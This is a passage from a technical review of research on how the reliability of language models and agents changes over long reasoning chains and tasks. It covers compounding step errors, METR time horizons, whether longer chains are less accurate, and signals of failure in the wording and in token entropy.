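Guo and colleagues chose the values to fit these results, so the close match in the table doesn't test the theory. They also compared the two kinds of curve on 5,000 puzzles, and the results favoured a rising error rate (p < 0.01). But they compared puzzles of different depths instead of early and late steps in one chain. A list of eight items never needs more than 28 swaps, so the deepest puzzles must use longer lists, and a swap in a longer list may simply be harder to track.

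Across twelve models, the number of steps at which accuracy fell to 50% ranged from 19 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 27. Larger versions of the same model took more steps to fall to that level, with Llama going from 20 steps at 8 billion parameters to 28 at 70 billion. Tasks that need high reliability allow far fewer steps. On the curve for GPT-4o, success drops below 95% after only two steps.

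Guo and colleagues attribute the limit to the models' architecture, partly because guidance barely improved accuracy. Encouraging a model to reason for longer added about one percentage point on average, and telling it the exact number of swaps required added 4 to 7 points. Letting it call an exact solver raised accuracy on the deeper puzzles from 17–42% to 76–94%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 chains of the ideal length added 0.9 points, but one small model and one fairly small training set are weak evidence about what training can achieve.

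Guo and colleagues have measured only a small part of the mechanism they propose. They suggest that a model's attention spreads more thinly as its chain grows, and they found this spreading in open models, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the error rate. The other 89% would have to come from weaker attention to the tokens that record the state, which they did not measure. They also caution that e₀ changes with the wording of the prompt, and that the bound applies to chains without any error, whereas their accuracy figures count every chain that ends with the correct list. Their prediction does not cover open-ended writing or ordinary word problems that need few steps.

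Some of the failed chains also don't look like accumulated slips. The model transposed parts of the state in 35% of all failures and misapplied an operation in 27%. It stopped too early in 21% and looped in 11%, which are problems with controlling the reasoning more than with tracking the state. In the remaining 6%, it invented a state.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues found another reason for error rates to rise. They gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any errors are in execution.

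All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without a chain of thought, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. These models made more mistakes in later turns, whereas a constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as right if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so the decline reflects new mistakes.

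To find out why accuracy fell over the conversation, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

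The simple formula gives the chance of an error-free chain, which depends only on how often a model errs when every earlier step is correct. Self-conditioning starts after the first error, so it does not change that chance. It matters when the model could otherwise recover, because it adds mistakes that the model must find and repair.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may not hold inside a single long chain, where the model's earlier mistakes stay in the text. In the Qwen3 test, the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to their old answers. The wrong numbers that Liao and colleagues planted did lower reasoning models' accuracy, but this shows that the models relied on a false result, not that they made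 new errors more often.

Self-conditioning may also affect agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They warn that the correctness of a step in these tasks is often a matter of opinion.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one go. In another version of the task, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, no model managed more than six words. The last column of the table shows the constant error rate that would produce each result.

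| Model, with thinking | Longest list at 80% success | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

DeepSeek-R1 handled more than 100 steps on these sums but fell to 50% at depth 29 on the list puzzles of Guo and colleagues. The number of steps a model can handle therefore depends on both the model and the task. The puzzles require the model to choose the swaps and keep track of a whole list, while adding requires it to track only a running total, and it can add the parts in any order.

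### The puzzle-collapse dispute

These experiments followed an argument that began in June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models eventually failed as puzzles got longer, and called their apparent reasoning an "illusion of thinking". Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan replied that this "reasoning cliff" was really an "agentic gap". Sinha and colleagues pointed out that the models followed the right plan for many steps before failing, and argued that they failed in executing the plan rather than in finding it.

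Compounding errors can make a model's accuracy drop suddenly as problems get longer, even if its error rate per step stays the same. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve it 88% of the time with 7 discs, 36% with 10 and under 2% with 12. A sudden drop in accuracy as discs are added is therefore poor evidence of a sudden loss of reasoning, though this doesn't settle what happened in the Apple experiments.

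### Harder tests of long reasoning

*LongCoT* tests whether models can handle long dependencies in more varied problems. The benchmark contains 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and an answer a program can check, but solving it requires a network of interdependent steps that can take tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The designers chose steps that leading models could do individually. At launch, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%.

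Scores like these can go out of date quickly. If a typical problem had 100 essential steps, a score of 9.8% would correspond to 97.7% accuracy per step. Cutting the error rate per step from 2.3% to 0.23% would raise the score to 79%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are well behind the best models of late 2026, so we can't use the launch scores to predict how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

*Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction* (Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim) found a similar weakness in formal logic. On problems in the programming language Prolog, the accuracy of all eight reasoning models tested fell to the level of guessing as the chain of deductions grew. The hardest problems needed only 22 levels of deduction but included 62,000 tokens of text, so the models also had to find the relevant facts in a long document.

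### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measurements of long tasks in 2026 express task length in human time instead of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents a set of mostly software tasks and records how long each takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time.

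These horizons have grown quickly. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

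Comparing a model's 50% and 80% horizons gives a rough test of the compounding formula. If the error rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but tdo reports 25 minutes.

The fitted curve also predicts success rates on longer tasks. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the horizon at any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with task length. GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.8.

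| Curve | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success at twice the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Rising error, GPT-4o on list puzzles | 41% | 15% |
| Constant error | 32% | 25% |
| METR's curve for GPT-5 | 18% | 36% |

GPT-5 fails more often on short tasks, and succeeds more often on long ones, than it would if its error rate were constant. This is the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found. The exact figures may be off, because METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026, after these estimates were made.

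Differences in difficulty could explain the flatter curve. Suppose GPT-5 always failed one task in nine, whatever its length, and had a constant error rate over time on the rest. Its 80% horizon would then be 18% of its 50% horizon, as in the table. Longer tasks would still be riskier, but many of the failures would depend on which task the agent got. The capability gaps that Subhnil and colleagues found in mathematics fit this pattern.

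Other data suggest that length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems' results on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30, and difficulty rose steadily only outside that range. A commenter in the forum discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* noted that some models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. Neither pattern should appear if every extra minute added the same risk on every task.

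### What day-long tasks imply for compounding

Some agents finish day-long tasks, so the formula's most pessimistic predictions are wrong. An agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake per minute of human work would complete an eight-hour task less than 1% of the time. A 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to a rate of about 0.03% per minute, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5.

The agents don't need to be that accurate at each step, because they can repair their mistakes. At the 72% recovery rate that Rahman and colleagues found in software engineering, an agent could make a potentially fatal mistake in 0.1% of minutes and still have a 40-hour horizon. That recovery depends on feedback such as failing tests, so a week-long horizon on software tasks doesn't mean a model without tools can reason for the equivalent of a week in a single chain.

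The long horizons are also uncertain. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon.

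Models do worse on less tidy work. The November update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

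*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's data with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The METR-based estimate of the best 80% horizon on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure for Google (about 9 minutes).

Such a large gap could arise even if agents don't make many more mistakes per minute on real work. Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If an agent can't do 15% of its tasks at any length, a constant error rate on the others makes the 80% horizon only 11% of the 50% horizon. If it can't do 20%, the 80% horizon is zero, however reliable the agent is on the other tasks.

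## Whether a longer chain is a less reliable one

Wrong chains are usually longer than right ones. *Know When to Stop* sampled 32 attempts at each of 30 AIME problems from Nemotron-4B, a small open reasoning model, and sorted all 960 chains into five groups by length. Accuracy dropped sharply from the shortest group to the longest. Hu and colleagues list other studies in which wrong answers came with longer chains. Length would be a very easy predictor to compute, since counting tokens doesn't require reading the chain.

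The link between length and error has three plausible explanations. Hard problems may cause both long chains and errors. An early error may make the chain longer, because the model continues from its mistake, as Zhu and colleagues observed. Or the extra writing may cause the error, for example when a model finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one.

Differences in problem difficulty alone can produce a strong link between longer chains and wrong answers. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems. Every attempt at an easy problem takes 2,000 tokens and 90% succeed, while every attempt at a hard one takes 10,000 tokens and 30% succeed. Right attempts then average 4,000 tokens and wrong ones 9,000. A forecaster that rates shorter chains as more likely to be right has an AUROC of 0.81 on the whole test, but only 0.5 among attempts at the same problem, because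 those are all the same length.

Two comparisons help distinguish the three explanations. The table shows what each explanation would predict on its own, though all three could be true at once.

| Explanation | Attempts at the same problem | Making the model think for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems cause both length and error | Wrong attempts are no longer than right ones | Accuracy doesn't fall |
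| An early error causes extra writing | Wrong attempts are longer | Accuracy doesn't fall |
| Extra writing causes error | Wrong attempts are longer | Accuracy falls |

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared right and wrong attempts at the same items by six open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. Wrong chains were still longer than right ones on visual puzzles and on questions that test intuitive reasoning. On the latter, right chains were about 28% shorter. On a third task, about relations between things, whether wrong chains were longer or shorter depended on the statistical analysis, and each model had made only five to eight errors. People, by contrast, took longer on successful attempts at the visual puzzles than on failed ones, perhaps because they sometimes give up early.

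Each model contributed only one attempt per item, so Wang was comparing different models. Repeated attempts by one model are better evidence. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, sampled five attempts per question, ranked them from shortest to longest and measured accuracy at each rank. In one task, they told the model that it had, say, an apple and an orange, included as many as five irrelevant statements full of numbers, and asked how many fruits it had. With five of these distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. But when the distractors were snippets of Python code, its accuracy barely changed with length.

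Difficulty can't explain the fall from 70% to 30%, because every rank covers the same questions. But the ranking doesn't show whether the extra length causes the errors. In the LessWrong discussion *Inverse scaling in test time compute*, a reader pointed out that a model that gets confused on one attempt might both write more and answer wrongly.

Accuracy can also be highest at an intermediate length. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and compared each attempt's length with the average length of the correct attempts at the same problem. On problems that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest near that average and lower for much shorter or much longer attempts. On easier and harder problems, length made little difference.

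Part of this peak comes from the method. If a problem has only two right attempts, both must lie within one standard deviation of their average, while wrong attempts can lie any distance away. Arithmetic also partly explains the flat results on easy and hard problems, because accuracy cannot vary much when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

### Longer attempts can be more inconsistent without being less accurate

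Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether a model that gets a question wrong makes the same mistake each time. They divided its error into two parts. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and it is large when the model keeps making the same mistake. Variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Together they make up the total:

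error = bias² + variance

The share of the total that comes from variance is what Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence.

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a model attempts it 20 times. Its ten shorter attempts give A four times and B six times. Its ten longer attempts give A four times and B, C and D twice each. The average answer of the shorter attempts is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, while a perfect model's would be 1 for A and 0 for every other option. Bias² is the sum of the squared differences between these two averages, (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6² = 0.72. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, because it is off by 1 on two options, so the average error of the shorter attempts is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

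| | Answers A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter attempts | 4, 6, 0, 0 | 40% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Longer attempts | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 40% | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

The longer attempts are less consistent but just as accurate. In this example they are also more useful as a group, because their most common answer is A, which is right, while the shorter attempts most often give B.

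Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They sampled each question at least 30 times. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they made three attempts with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt. They then split each question's attempts at the median length. For Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, error-incoherence was clearly higher in the longer half, but accuracy was similar in both. They got the same result on SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering tasks, when they split agents' runs by the number of actions. Some of the inconsistency on GPQA may come from the changing examples in the prompts.

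Questions that took more reasoning on average had higher error-incoherence and lower accuracy. But this comparison doesn't control for the difficulty of the questions, and the drop in accuracy mostly disappeared in comparisons between attempts at the same question.

On tasks like these, the unusual length of an attempt for its question would hardly help predict whether its answer is right. But if the answer is wrong, the length suggests that the same answer is less likely to recur in other attempts. Averaging several attempts then helps more, because it reduces variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

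### Making models think for longer

To find out whether extra writing causes errors, researchers have to change the amount of writing themselves. Gema and colleagues did this by asking models for different amounts of thinking. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer on the counting task, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with number distractors, and to about 80% with code distractors. The researchers chose the thinking budgets, so the drop cannot be explained by the model writing more on attempts where it was already confused. In the chains, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors.

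Other results from the same experiments suggest that difficulty with a problem makes models reason longer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the counting task did not fall steeply when the researchers set the reasoning budget, as it had when length varied naturally. On logic puzzles, o3-mini became more accurate when they asked for more effort, even though its naturally longer attempts at a puzzle were less accurate than its shorter ones. Gema and colleagues also designed their tasks to provoke failures, and they found no decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Hägele and colleagues found that larger budgets raised accuracy on GPQA.

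More thinking usually helps newer models too, and the first increase often brings the largest gain. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes without reasoning, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests whether models can work out what context-dependent words such as "this" refer to. GPT-5.2's score rose from 15.6% without reasoning to 94.2% at its highest setting. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each lost accuracy at one step up in effort, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro varied by less than 2.5 percentage points across all settings.

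A total score can hide which tasks a model gains and loses when its reasoning effort increases. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) counted both at each increase. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from "high" to "xhigh" on 89 terminal tasks, it solved five new ones and failed eight that it had solved before. When they raised the open model Inkling from low to medium on GPQA, it correctly answered 21 new questions and missed five that it had answered correctly before.

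When a model solves a task with less thinking but fails it with more, the cause may be chance rather than harm from the extra thinking. If 20 tasks each have a 50% chance of success, a second run at the same setting will, on average, solve five tasks that the first run failed and fail five that it solved. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting. In a separate check with four runs, they found that such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

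Developers can also shorten chains through training. *Know When to Stop* gave Nemotron-4B a bonus for short right answers. The model scored 58.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 61.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and recovered less often from a wrong intermediate answer. When He and colleagues penalised length in Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy improved on many problems that the model had previously solved 25% to 50% of the time. But the training also rewarded right answers, so the shorter chains may not have caused the improvement. With Qwen3-4B, the same penalty shortened chains at first, but they later grew again, mainly because wrong answers became longer.

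Lengthening a chain can therefore cause errors, most clearly when a question contains tempting distractions. On ordinary problems, the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that difficult problems and failing attempts lead to long chains.

### Right answers lost and wrong answers rescued

Researchers can track how a model's answer changes along a single chain by stopping the model at many points and making it answer immediately. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did this after every line of reasoning. They counted a right answer as lost if the model gave it at some point but finished with a wrong one.

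Further thinking also corrects wrong answers. The share of questions on which this happens is at least the increase in accuracy between answering without reasoning and answering after the full chain, because that increase equals the share of answers corrected minus the share that went from right to wrong.

| Model and test | Right without reasoning | Right after the full chain | Lost along the way | Rescued, at least |
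|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 22.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 20.3% | 27.1% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 33.3% | 27.8% |

The two right-hand columns aren't directly comparable. A lost answer could have been right at any point in the chain, even briefly, by luck. GPQA questions have four options, so five independent guesses would include the right one 76% of the time, and Qwen3's chains on GPQA averaged about 125 steps. Lucky guesses are much rarer on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but its rates are rough because an exam year has only 30 problems.

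Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the main cause. In their tests with images, models lost answers more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), even though guessing works better on multiple-choice questions. But the free-form questions may have been harder.

Brief changes of answer are common and often mean little. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3 models answer after every sentence. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed and then returned within a few sentences about three times per chain on average. They therefore suggest counting a new answer only after it has lasted for several sentences. Across all their tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. Much of a chain's length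 may therefore neither improve nor harm the answer.

Stopping a model early can lower its accuracy, which suggests that continued writing does not usually do harm. Caldarella and colleagues stopped models that reason about images once their answer had stayed the same for five steps, and average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised Qwen3's score on GPQA from 55.8% to 77.9%, but that requires knowing the right answer.

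### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Accuracy peaks when further reasoning makes the model lose as many right answers as it corrects wrong ones. Suppose a model has 40 of 100 problems right after a short chain. Over the next thousand tokens, it corrects 10% of its 60 wrong answers and loses 2% of its right ones, for a net gain of about five. Later it has 70 right, and most of the other 30 are beyond its ability. Over another thousand tokens, it corrects only 3% of the wrong answers, or about 0.9, and still loses 2% of the right ones, or 1.4. Accuracy starts to fall even though the rate at which the model loses right answers hasn't changed.

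Accuracy peaks earlier on easy problems because the model soon has few wrong answers left to correct. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When More Thinking Hurts* by cutting off reasoning at a fixed token budget and adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish sooner. The best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest of five levels of mathematics problems and about 7,500 for the hardest.

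The peak also depends on how quickly a model finds correct answers and how well it keeps them. A better model may peak earlier because it solves the same problems sooner, or later because it keeps solving hard ones as its chain grows. On 60 AIME problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gained two percentage points when its budget rose from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, while s1-32B, another open model, gained only half a point.

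The rise in these results is much clearer than the fall. The DeepSeek model's score rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000, a drop of less than one problem in 60. Zhou and colleagues also report that lost answers outnumber rescued ones beyond about 7,000 tokens, but their counts are inconsistent with the size of the test. From 1,000 tokens onwards they list 142 rescues and 31 losses, which would be a net gain of 111 right answers on only 60 problems.

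When models choose how long to reason, accuracy can also fall with length because the longest chains tend to come from the hardest problems. In tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that errors clustered among the longest responses, most clearly on the most complex of three benchmarks.

### Using length in a forecast

While a model is still writing, a forecaster knows only the chain's length so far, which can be useful if there are earlier attempts at the same problem to compare it with. Suppose 60 of 100 earlier attempts succeeded, and 54 of the successes and 20 of the 40 failures finished within 8,000 tokens. Only six of the 26 longer attempts succeeded, so a new attempt still running at 8,000 tokens has about a 23% chance of success, down from 60% at the start. If right and wrong attempts had similar lengths, as the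 GPQA results suggest they often do, the estimate would barely change.

Without earlier attempts at the same problem to compare it with, a long chain is mainly a sign that the problem is hard. Length can still help a user decide which answers to distrust, but the user cannot tell from it which of several attempts at one problem is failing.

A token threshold also applies only to the model and effort setting it came from. Sun and colleagues found that, on terminal tasks GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, "xhigh" cost 2.5 times as much as "low" because the model reasoned more and took more steps. A threshold set at "low" would flag many successful attempts at "xhigh".

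The studies that compared attempts at the same problem used models from 2025 or earlier, so the link between length and reliability could be weaker or stronger in GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Outsiders could check by sampling repeated attempts at each problem and comparing the token counts of correct and incorrect ones.

A chain's length also does not show whether the model is making progress or repeating itself. Among Nemotron-4B's chains of similar length, wrong ones recomputed the same numbers and contradicted themselves more often than right ones. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that on AIME 2024 problems, the probability of backtracking near the end of a chain was 21% to 25% in wrong chains and 4% to 5% in right ones.

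## Warning signs in the text and the token probabilities

The wording and token probabilities of a chain of thought provide information that its length does not, and they can be analyzed without access to the model's hidden states. Most studies test these signals on finished chains, so they measure how well the signals detect unreliable reasoning and give only limited evidence of how well they could predict it.

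### Words of doubt and stated confidence

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, looked for words that are more common in failing chains. They collected finished chains from DeepSeek-R1 and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose full reasoning was still visible. The questions came from Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many fields. For each common word, they compared the accuracy of chains containing it with the average accuracy.

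The words "complexity", "guess", "stuck" and "hard" in a chain of thought had the strongest links to wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 got 72.5% of the Omni-MATH problems right, but only about 30% when its chain contained "guess". Claude's accuracy dropped less, from 69% to about 55%. No word reliably indicated a right answer.

A rule that calls an answer wrong if its chain contains any of the five worst words had a Matthews correlation of 0.31 on Omni-MATH and 0.22 on Humanity's Last Exam, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence did much worse, at 0.07 and 0.09. On Humanity's Last Exam, both models were right about 9% of the time, and their stated confidence was off by roughly 80 percentage points.

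Asking a model directly whether its answer is right may not help either. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on 300 school-level word problems. Accuracy was 63.0% across all answers and 63.3% among the 74% that the model rated most likely to be right.

Ordinary hedging is also a weak sign of a wrong answer. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that the correlation between correctness and the share of sentences containing words such as "might" or "perhaps" ranged from −0.24 to −0.04. The median share was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, so hedging partly reflects how hard the questions are.

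The same may be true of the list of harmful words. It includes "combination", "positions", "constraints" and "four", which could just be common in counting problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 58% of discrete mathematics problems, a category that includes counting, and 78% of algebra problems. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues did not compare attempts at the same problem, so their results don't show whether the words can be used to tell a failing attempt from a successful one. Outsiders also can't apply the list to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because the full chains of these models are hidden.

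### Doubt and self-correction in attempts at the same problem

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, did make that comparison. They first had GPT-4o label nine behaviours in 15,282 finished responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, about half of them models that work with images. For each behaviour they calculated

lift = P(correct, if the behaviour is present) − P(correct, if it is absent)

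They then sampled eight chains from Qwen3-4B on each of 250 mathematics problems and calculated the difference within each problem. The table gives the results for text-only models, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | All problems and models together | Same problem, thinking model | Same problem, non-thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning | +80 | +31 | +52 |
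| Correcting an earlier step | +12 | +27 | +8 |
| Considering alternatives | +1 | +5 | +3 |
| Expressing doubt | −14 | +1 | −9 |

Among the thinking model's attempts at the same problem, expressing doubt had almost no link to failure, although the two appear linked when all the problems are pooled. Thinking models express doubt much more often than other models, apparently even in successful attempts. The non-thinking model seldom expressed doubt, but its doubt was a modest warning sign of failure.

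The large figures for well-matched confidence are harder to interpret because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling. This may have made it more likely to rate the reasoning behind right answers as strong and the confidence as justified. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that only 3.4% of lucky guesses in text-only models received the label, so it didn't simply mark right answers. But GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses. A forecaster wouldn't have the correct answer and might not be able to reproduce the label.

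These behaviours usually first appeared about a third of the way through a chain, so they could be used in a forecast, though Nyandwi and colleagues didn't test one. They also found the same ranking of behaviours in seven leading models on graduate-level science questions, but only in the visible responses.

Changes of approach were a worse sign than self-correction. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with reinforcement learning. They used GPT-4o to check over a million finished chains, from mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, for changes of approach. About 6% of the chains contained one, and these were usually less accurate than the rest.

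The two results are compatible. A model can correct one step without changing its approach, and Qwen3-4B was trained far more on long reasoning than the models d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied. A correction also shows that something went wrong earlier, so whether it is a good or bad sign depends on how often the model's corrections succeed.

Repeated switching may be more informative than a single change. *TRACES* (2026) found that wrong chains on mathematics problems switched more often between building an answer and checking it. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that right answers were more common when a model spent less of its chain reviewing earlier work and fewer of its steps on failed attempts.

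### Entropy and margin for one token

Token probabilities can reveal uncertainty that does not appear in the model's text. One measure is token entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Another is the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the larger.

Suppose the next token has four candidates, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The entropy is 0.306 + 0.347 + 0.230 + 0.150 = 1.03, and the margin is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. A small margin, like high entropy, indicates uncertainty about the next token.

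Thoria and colleagues used these two measures and three others: the negative logarithm of the top probability, the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability, and the share of recorded candidates nearly tied with the top one (those with at least 90% of its probability). The table compares the example above with two other cases, assuming 200 recorded candidates.

| Measure | 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | Two tokens at 0.50 | One token at 0.50, 100 at 0.005 |
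|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.03 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Margin | 0.35 | 0 | 0.495 |
| −ln p₁ | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tokens to cover 90% | 3 | 2 | 81 |
| Share nearly tied | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Which case is the most uncertain depends on the measure. Entropy is highest in the last case, where half the probability is spread over a hundred unlikely tokens, but the margin is smallest when two tokens are tied.

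A minority of tokens account for most of the entropy in a chain. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost none of it, and that the highest-entropy tokens were mainly transition words. A chain's average entropy may therefore depend heavily on how often the model reaches a point where it could change direction. Researchers still disagree about what high entropy means at these points, and *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) says it is unclear whether the tokens mark real forks in the reasoning or just uncertainty.

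### Entropy in attempts at the same problem

*REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that entropy carries information about the attempt, and not only about the problem. It sampled 20 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 500 competition problems. The model had both right and wrong attempts on 463 of the problems, and on 88% of those the wrong attempts had higher average entropy. The median increase was 84%.

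This comparison overstates how well entropy would work on a single attempt. Ding and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a problem's wrong attempts, which removes much of the noise, and one long, rambling attempt could dominate the average. When they scored attempts individually, the AUROC was 0.75 for average entropy and 0.68 for the highest entropy of any token. Those figures combine easy and hard problems, so the AUROC within a single problem could be lower. They also scored only finished attempts, from a model that doesn't write very long chains.

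Wrong attempts had lower entropy on problems the model usually failed than on problems it usually solved. Entropy is therefore better at detecting errors a model makes occasionally than errors it makes consistently, which fits the rise in entropy that Zhu and colleagues saw at the step where a chain went wrong.

### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

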